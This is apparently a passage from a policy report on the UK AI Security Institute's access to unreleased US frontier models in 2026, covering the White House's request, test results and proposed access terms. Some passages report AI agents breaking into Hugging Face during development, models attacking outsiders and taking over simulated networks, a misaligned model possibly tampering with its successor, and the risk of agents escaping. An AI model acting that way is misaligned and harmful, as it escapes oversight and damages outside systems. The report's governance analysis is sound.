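The published accounts differ on which models the request covered. Kelly links it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Stan describes a request about new models in general and names only Mythos 5.1 as one that Anthropic had held back. Kelly's count of two refusals by Anthropic in a month therefore depends on treating the request as a refusal to share Opus 5.5, which neither company confirmed.

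Nobody has published the date of the request either. If it came before 1 September, it would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If it came later, Anthropic either made that decision alone or acted on an earlier understanding with the government.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) recounts that the Telegraph credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. That explanation reflects well on Narayan, a British minister, and the American side has not given its own. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

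Access was interrupted for longer than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. Seventeen days is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, and the request was already in force when Politico learned of it. By 11 October, 40 days had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, and neither Anthropic nor AISI has announced that the institute received the model afterwards.

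The reversal may also have been narrower than the headlines suggested. Politico described a request to wait until American agencies had tested a model, while the Straits Times describes the abandoned request as one not to share models with AISI before release. The White House could drop its objection to sharing before release and still insist that its own agencies test models first.

### The official reason

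A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official also said, "Because they're American companies", and called US-first review "our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force for a model like Mythos 5.1, which is skilled at hacking and has relaxed safeguards. An ally's intelligence agencies could use such a model against American systems before anyone had fixed their flaws.

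But AISI mostly attacks practice networks it has built for testing. If a test did reveal a real flaw in commercial software, AISI could help secure American systems by reporting it to the software's maker and to the Americans. The delay also doesn't suit its aim, because checking and repairing flaws can easily take longer than a review of a few weeks.

The argument is weaker still for a model about to go on general sale, because criminals could start using it a few days after AISI received it. AISI often gets a version with the safeguards off, which the public never does. The White House could cite that difference, but it would be a reason to demand strict security from AISI, which an American review does not improve.

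The remark about American companies explains why Washington can make the request but gives no reason for Britain to wait. It also only partly fits Google DeepMind, which has an American owner but is headquartered in London. The Telegraph listed Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google DeepMind is included, a US-first rule could make the British government wait to test a model built partly in London.

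Outsiders can't check whether US-first review was the policy for "every" model. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In April AISI had been among the first outside testers of Mythos Preview. In June the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

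The policy therefore probably began no earlier than June. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the official's claim. A US-first rule allows an ally to test second, and American agencies may have finished early enough for AISI to test the model before launch. The public does not know how long the Americans spent testing it, or whether they were still testing Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released that model.

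### What a US-first rule leaves inside 30 days

Under the June executive order, a developer can give the US government a model up to 30 days before release. An ally gets the time left after the American review and the handover, in which the developer has to set up accounts and agree the terms of the test. The table assumes that the developer uses all 30 days and that the handover takes two of them.

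| Length of American review | Days left for the ally | What AISI could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21 | Its standard tests, and some of its deeper ones |
| 14 days | 14 | Its standard tests, with little time to repeat a faulty one |
| 21 days | 7 | Its automated tests, with a hurried write-up |
| 28 days | 0 | Nothing before release |

No public document sets the length of the American review, so any row could describe a real case. The figures are based on the maximum of 30 days, so the ally may get less time than they show. If a developer gave the Americans a model 14 days before release and their review took ten days, the ally would have two days.

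Even the first row falls short of the EU code's minimum of 20 business days for external evaluators. Thirty calendar days contain at most 22 business days, so if the review and handover together took three, the ally would have at most 19.

If both governments tested at once, as they appear to have done in 2024, each would have nearly the full 30 days. The White House could still review every model, but it would lose its head start. It needs that head start only if it aims to repair American systems first, since it can judge a model just as well while an ally is testing it.

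The window matters less for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to Americans first. AISI could have tested it after 1 September and still finished before British banks or agencies began to use it. A model that a company keeps for internal use has no launch date, so the window has no fixed end, but the Americans also have no deadline for finishing their tests.

### The argument over relying on access

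Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the news about Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". According to The Next Web, he wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

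President Trump has similarly said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). AISI governs very little because it cannot block a release, but that may not matter to a president who objects to such interference in principle.

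The White House gave way within weeks, but this weakens McBride's argument less than it seems to. Access returned only after a British minister had lobbied for it, and the White House could withdraw it again as quietly as before.

AISI can do much of its work without anyone's permission. Anyone can download a model with public weights, and AISI found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July, AISI and the American institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another open model. If AISI lost all early access, it could still study many of the same dangers about half a year late. That would be too late to warn a hospital about a new closed model, but early enough to help the government prepare for when criminals can run an equally capable model on their own machines.

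Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, but they conclude that the institute should broaden its work. It could help set the standards that private firms must meet before they check AI systems in critical infrastructure, and lead research on how to verify what AI systems and agents have done. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. McBride is right that Britain should not build its whole strategy on a favour from Washington, but his remark about AISI itself goes too far unless early access is the institute's only purpose.

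Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If so, a US-first rule lets the institute with less capacity test first, and its pace determines how much time AISI gets. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But American reviewers can also call on the National Security Agency, so comparing only the two institutes understates Washington's testing capacity.

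The precedent is harder to judge. The White House withdrew its request, which weakens any claim that US-first review is now settled practice. But other companies have probably noticed that Anthropic released a major model without AISI's tests and faced no visible consequences.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The White House only made a request, so a company that wanted to cooperate with Britain could have cited a British legal duty as its reason for refusing that request. But a law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not selling it there.

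Preston Byrne, a lawyer, offered a different explanation on X. He wrote that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". No official has cited British speech laws as a reason for the request.

### What AISI has tested since

OpenAI gave AISI early access again within about a month of the reversal. The evidence on Anthropic is much thinner.

| Model | Release | Did AISI test it before release? |
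|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not; the companies have not confirmed it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 18 November | Yes, from 10 to 13 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Not publicly known |

#### OpenAI's models

AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. It had tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for a model to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful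 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

De Zoete wrote on X that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". His surprise is a good argument for early access. AISI probably knows as much about these models as any government body outside the United States, and it still misjudged what the next one could do. An ally relying on forecasts instead of tests would probably have done worse.

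AISI had four working days for the test, from 10 to 13 November. That is a fifth of the EU code's minimum, although AISI may have had the model on other days for other tests. It could complete 12 runs only because it had built the network beforehand and did several runs at once. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could complete about two consecutive runs in four days. With more time, AISI might also have been able to correct the set-up error that gave the models extra initial access and run the test again.

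AISI finished testing about five days before the launch, which gave OpenAI some time to act on the results. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability at launch, and AISI said its own results supported that rating. There is no public evidence that AISI's testing changed OpenAI's plans.

The access was not especially deep. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that OpenAI turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. A test of this kind needs only the first access level, AL1.

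The November dates are consistent with a US-first rule but do not prove that one exists. If OpenAI gave the US government the model a full 30 days before launch, the Americans received it around 19 October and had it for about three weeks before AISI began testing. But OpenAI may have given it to both governments on the same day, and neither the company nor either government has said which happened.

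The case of GPT-6 Astra shows that early access does not guarantee an early warning. AISI had the model before its September release and found that it would readily attack outsiders in simulations. But AISI did not report until 1 December, about three months after the launch, that the model could take over a hardened network. Part of the delay came from AISI's pause in high-risk testing. Washington's request does not explain the delay, because OpenAI had already shared the model.

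#### Anthropic's models

Public evidence does not show whether AISI tested Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts included nothing on either model or on Mythos 5.1. That is weak evidence that no test took place, because AISI does not publish everything it does and took 18 days after the end of testing to publish its results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

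AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models. The institute said it expected to test other developers' frontier models "in the future", which suggests it had not yet run Mythos 5.2 on Zero Energy. AISI could still have tested the model's safeguards or its knowledge of biology.

The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether withholding Mythos 5.1 had been a one-off decision or a policy. Anthropic has since released several models, and neither the company nor AISI has said publicly whether the institute saw any of them first.

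## Terms for allied access under discussion, October to December 2026

When Washington dropped its September request, AISI regained early access to American models, but nobody published terms that would prevent another interruption. Since then, governments, developers and private testers have made several arrangements that each settle part of the problem. A full agreement would have to set at least eight terms.

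| Term | Narrow option | Broad option | Main cost of the broad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which allies | One trusted institute | Every institute that passes a security check | More places that could leak |
| Which models | Those about to go on sale | Also those a company keeps for its own staff | Reveals the developer's research plans |
| When | After the home government's review | Throughout development | Developer's staff time; slower research |
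| How deep | Prompts and answers | Employee-like access to systems and staff | Foreign officials learn trade secrets |
| Where the model runs | The developer's servers | The ally's own machines | A second copy for thieves to steal |
| Who may publish | The developer approves every word | The institute, with narrow redactions | Rivals and attackers learn from the report |
| Who hears of a dangerous finding | The developer | The developer, both governments and other allies | The finding may leak before the repair |
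| Who may end access | The developer or its government, at will | Either, but only for listed reasons | Harder to stop an ally that misuses the model |

### Which allies

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. Their institutes will regularly exchange information on frontier models' abilities, new risks and testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive reports will go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The two governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not promise access to any model.

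Using Five Eyes channels saves time, because the alliance already has vetted staff and secure networks. But it excludes Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, some of which have institutes that could contribute more to testing than New Zealand could. Even with a secure channel, AISI's contracts with developers would still have to name Canada as a permitted recipient of the results.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, covers more countries but requires less of them. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). A company could keep that promise by having an American non-profit test its models, without giving any allied institute access. The United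 States did not sign, so the White House can still ask the companies to hold a model back.

A list of institutes that had passed the same security inspection would be fairer than either arrangement, and would give Japan or France a definite goal. However, someone would have to run the inspections and occasionally tell an allied government that its institute had failed.

### Which models, and when

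In its 12 October paper on best practice, AISI said that current ways of managing risk have fallen behind, partly because risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a real incident to argue for earlier testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, so no test of a final version could have caught the problem. Apollo adds that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but its interest does not affect the point about timing.

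Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Giving a foreign government such access is a larger step, but the exercise shows that the practical obstacles are manageable.

An ally also has to know that a model exists before it can ask to test it. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relates that Axios has described the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime" under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An agreement on internal models would therefore need to require that the ally be notified when a model passes some level of ability, since the model may never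 be launched publicly.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed period for testing unreleased frontier models. A developer would file a hash of a model's weights with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before its staff could use the model for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, so the auditor could later check that the company was using the version it had filed. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, with an exception for emergencies. The wait would start at ten days and might eventually rise to 90.

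The proposal does not mention allies, but the wait would give an allied institute time to test. Ten days is just about enough for AISI's automated tests and a write-up, provided it works alongside the Americans rather than after them. How much the wait would hurt the developer depends on how fast it improves its models. If a company produces a clearly better model every 60 days, a ten-day wait would leave its staff using the older one for a sixth of the time. With a 90-day wait, each model would be out of date before anyone could use it, and the company would fight hard against such a rule, especially if its rivals were in countries without one.

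### How deep, and on whose machines

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR a fairly complete package for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It included hosted access to the final version and to one without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the software around the model, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). An allied institute could reasonably ask for at least the same, because OpenAI has already prepared it.

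Some testers have since gained much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

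*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that assessors who work inside an AI company can do deeper assessments under stronger security. It recommends that they start with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the company's models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended.

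Those priorities only partly match an ally's. AISI needs to ask its own secret questions of a version without safeguards to find out whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, and it can do that from London. Somebody has to examine the company's systems to find out whether agents inside the company might escape onto the internet, but that person need not be British. An ally could rely on METR to assess the risk of escape and focus its own negotiations on access for pathogen testing.

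Placing an allied official inside an American company would be harder than placing a METR employee. The official answers to ministers, may have to report what they learn, and could need an export licence before reading a design document. Seconding the official to the American institute's team might be easier, if the US government agreed. Under the developers' recent agreements with private testers, the model stays on company systems, and little suggests that any developer would let an ally hold a copy.

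Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. An institute that runs the same test on every company's models can compare them, which a team embedded in one company cannot easily do.

### Who may publish

Private testers have accepted quite different terms on publication.

| Arrangement | What the company controls | What the tester keeps |
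|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to review and approve the published text | METR could tell readers about this condition |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn | Anthropic can redact non-public information | METR can say that Anthropic made redactions, and whether its findings depend on them |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The assessors publish independently |

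*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But Anthropic can redact them, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely give its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

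Anthropic did not use this power to hide an awkward conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published separately on the same day, agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. A second opinion would help, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

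An allied institute writes for both ministers and the public, and the two versions need different rules. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep secrets from rival companies, a concern that barely applies to a classified briefing in London. The agreement could let the institute tell its ministers everything and allow redactions only in the public version. The developer would then have to trust everyone who read the briefing, so it would probably want their names. METR's right to disclose the existence and importance of redactions is a good model for the public version. The agreement should also limit how long a company can ask to delay publication, or the company could postpone a warning until after the launch it concerns.

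### Who must hear of a dangerous finding

If AISI found that an unreleased model could break into a common type of hospital system, the developer would need to know so that it could repair its safeguards. British ministers would want to warn hospitals, as would every other government whose hospitals use the system. Telling one party first would give it an advantage, while telling all of them at once would make a leak more likely.

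An agreement could copy deadlines from laws on reporting incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set different periods according to severity. These rules cover incidents, but the same approach would work for an institute's test results. An institute that found a danger to life could tell the developer and both governments within 72 hours, even if it had not had time to repeat the test. It could take longer to report a minor weakness, so that it could repeat the test and avoid some false alarms.

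The recent arrangements are vaguer. The signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents but did not say how quickly. Britain and Canada agreed on channels for sensitive reports but published no deadline. According to Butcher, the British government also plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the amendment, ministers would learn of an attack on a British power company after it had happened, but an American developer would not have to warn them that its model could carry one out.

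### Who may end access

The independent writer SE Gyges doubts that any access a company can withdraw is a real check on it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed some of those ties. A government institute should be more independent, since its budget and its staff's careers depend less on the industry's goodwill. But it too holds no authority over a company that the company cannot revoke, as events in September showed.

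Neither a developer nor the US government is likely to give up the power to end access, and they should have it in an emergency. If an institute has lost a login, or its test is attacking real people, the developer must be able to stop the test within minutes. In other cases, the agreement could require written reasons for ending access and let a test already under way finish. It could also require the US government to consult the ally before asking a developer to withhold a model. That would not have guaranteed AISI access in September, but British ministers would have learned of the American policy from the US government rather than from missing tests.

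Developers have their own reasons to keep giving access. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that AISI's director said in March 2025 that companies shared unreleased models without any legal requirement because they wanted to know about dangers in their software. That is plausible, and the repairs companies made that year support it. But the motive weakens as companies gain other testers. Anthropic, for example, needs AISI less now that METR works on site.

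### Sharing the findings without the model

Washington could also keep the model in the United States and share only the test results with allies. This would avoid nearly all the arguments about logins, copies and foreign staff. This approach worked well in a case in December.

On 2 December three US agencies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms.

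The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that his agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on next-generation cryptography that Monday, but he said the discovery was separate. He would not name the algorithms, and when asked who had made the discovery, he referred journalists to the Americans (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

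Anthropic and OpenAI announced these weaknesses on 5 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies would not publish their methods. By then, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, and the administration and the companies were coordinating what they said.

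The NCSC could have checked the discovery without seeing either model, because British cryptographers could work through the mathematics themselves if they had the method. Whitehouse did not say whether they had done so or had accepted the Americans' word. The agency could also work out which British systems used the affected algorithms and whether its existing plans were adequate. It did not change its timetable, under which the most important systems are due to move to quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2030.

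Other things it could not check from a briefing on the weakness alone:

- How long the Americans had known. The companies are withholding their exact timelines, so outsiders cannot tell whether Britain heard within days or months.
- Whether the models had found anything else, or would if somebody asked them different questions.
- How soon a rival's model could make the same discovery. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", but that depends on what other models can do and how much computing power they need.

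The last of these matters most for planning. According to Constantin, Axios reported that the companies had told the National Security Agency they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. It is unclear whether the NCSC heard that too. An institute with its own access could have tried the model on related problems and measured how its success changed with more computing power. It would still have needed the right specialists and a lot of its own computing power.

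Sharing findings therefore works best for discoveries that the recipient can verify, such as a software flaw, a way around a model's safeguards or a mathematical proof. It works badly for reassurance. If American testers tell Britain that a model gave no useful help with a biological weapon, the British cannot judge whether the test was competent unless they know which questions the testers asked, how many times, with which tools and for how long.

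The United States could improve on this by running an ally's questions on the model and returning the full answers. Britain, for example, would get evidence about the dangers it cared about while the model stayed under American control, but it would have to show its secret questions to the US government. The closest allies may accept this, since they already share such secrets. Japan or France might prefer to send less sensitive questions and accept a weaker test.

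This approach also favours allies with strong intelligence ties. In December, the information passed between cyber agencies, apparently without AISI's involvement. A country outside the Five Eyes cannot assume it would have received the same call.

### What a legal demand can secure

The EU has gone furthest towards compelling access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

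Those powers are strongest over models already on sale in Europe, and much less certain over models that a company is still developing in California. By mid-October, after the summer's break-ins, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Those investigations may eventually settle whether the law covers such testing.

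A legal demand can also lead a company to keep a model off the European market. In an invented example, a model on general sale might earn €2 billion in Europe before its successor replaces it. If the company thinks that giving European officials a version without safeguards carries a 1 per cent chance of a leak costing €5 billion, the expected loss is €50 million, and it will comply. A specialised hacking model offered to a few dozen European organisations might earn only €20 million, so at the same estimated risk the company does better by not offering it in Europe.

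The models that most worry governments are the easiest to withhold. Pressure from Washington would make companies more likely to withhold them from Europe, because a company facing a European demand to hand over a model and an American request not to could satisfy both by not selling it there. Anthropic's American-only release of Mythos 5.1 shows that a company can launch a major model without selling it in Europe, though there is no evidence that European law was the reason. If a company withheld a model, European banks and hospitals would lose a tool for defending themselves, and European officials would still not have tested it.

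A law could close this gap by making access to all of a company's frontier models a condition of selling any of them in Europe. Withholding one model from sale would no longer exempt it, and few companies would give up the whole European market to avoid sharing it. But if the US government forbade the company to share that model, the company could not obey both laws, and governments would have to settle the dispute in trade negotiations.

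#### Britain's missing bill

The British government accepted in its response to an earlier committee's report that Britain needed AI legislation. It promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the bill then in preparation as an attempt to address public safety risks while supporting economic growth. Burnham has since indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

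Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20. In a letter about the Hugging Face incident, published by Parliament, ministers were asked directly whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

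Britain would have less leverage than the EU if it legislated alone, because its market is much smaller. In the invented example above, developers would earn less from Britain but have the same fear of a leak, so they would keep more models off the British market. A modest law might do more good by requiring developers to tell AISI about serious incidents and about new models above some level of ability. This would put little burden on companies and would at least let AISI know what to ask for.

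#### The American bills

Three main proposals are before Congress, and none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The main provisions reported so far concern American agencies and evaluators, and none gives a foreign institute a role.

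The bills could still affect allies considerably. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, whereas the American government now only requests review. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If the bill let those evaluators share their findings with listed allies or host an allied colleague, that provision would help an ally more than any law it could pass itself. If the final text made the findings secret by default, allies could end up with less than they have now. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, so allies have time to ask for the provisions they want.

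### If access fails

An institute that loses early access can still test a model on the day it goes on sale, but only with the safeguards on, as any customer does. Its warning would come days or weeks after release. That delay is tolerable for a slow-moving danger but much more serious for hacking, because attackers can start using the model the day it is released.

Open models are becoming a better substitute for closed ones because they are catching up in hacking ability. They now trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). An institute that can study only open models is therefore less far behind than it used to be, but so are criminals. An ally also can't count on seeing a closed model before its enemies use it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, warned in October that hostile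 states could steal one, according to Butcher.

Some of the most useful research does not depend on a developer's cooperation. In October the AI Security Institute published a study of open-weight protein models, which biologists use to design and analyse proteins. The researchers found that removing dangerous material from such models' training data was effective, but further training might undo the effect. In a second study the institute tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Many governments favour restricting the most dangerous tools to approved users, but this would be much less effective if an agent could rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it.

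Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to broaden its work. They think it could act as an honest broker on technical problems because it belongs to neither AI superpower. AISI could work with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research, on the verification research they propose, while the national accreditation service certified testing firms that met its standards. They also point out that Britain's AI assurance industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. That is a reason to support the industry, but certified firms would depend on developers for early access, just as AISI does.

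This year's American restrictions have led MPs to argue that relying on allies for critical technology is risky and that Britain should set realistic aims for its own capabilities in fields such as AI and quantum computing, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*. Building a frontier model would be slow and very expensive. It would be cheaper to work more closely with a developer well established in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, with which AISI has signed a new research agreement.

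Much of an ally's protection depends on preparations it can make without seeing any model. When the cryptography warning came, about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already used quantum-resistant encryption, according to Martin. Engineers had adopted it to guard against quantum computers, which may still be years away, but it also protected people against weaknesses that no British tester had found.
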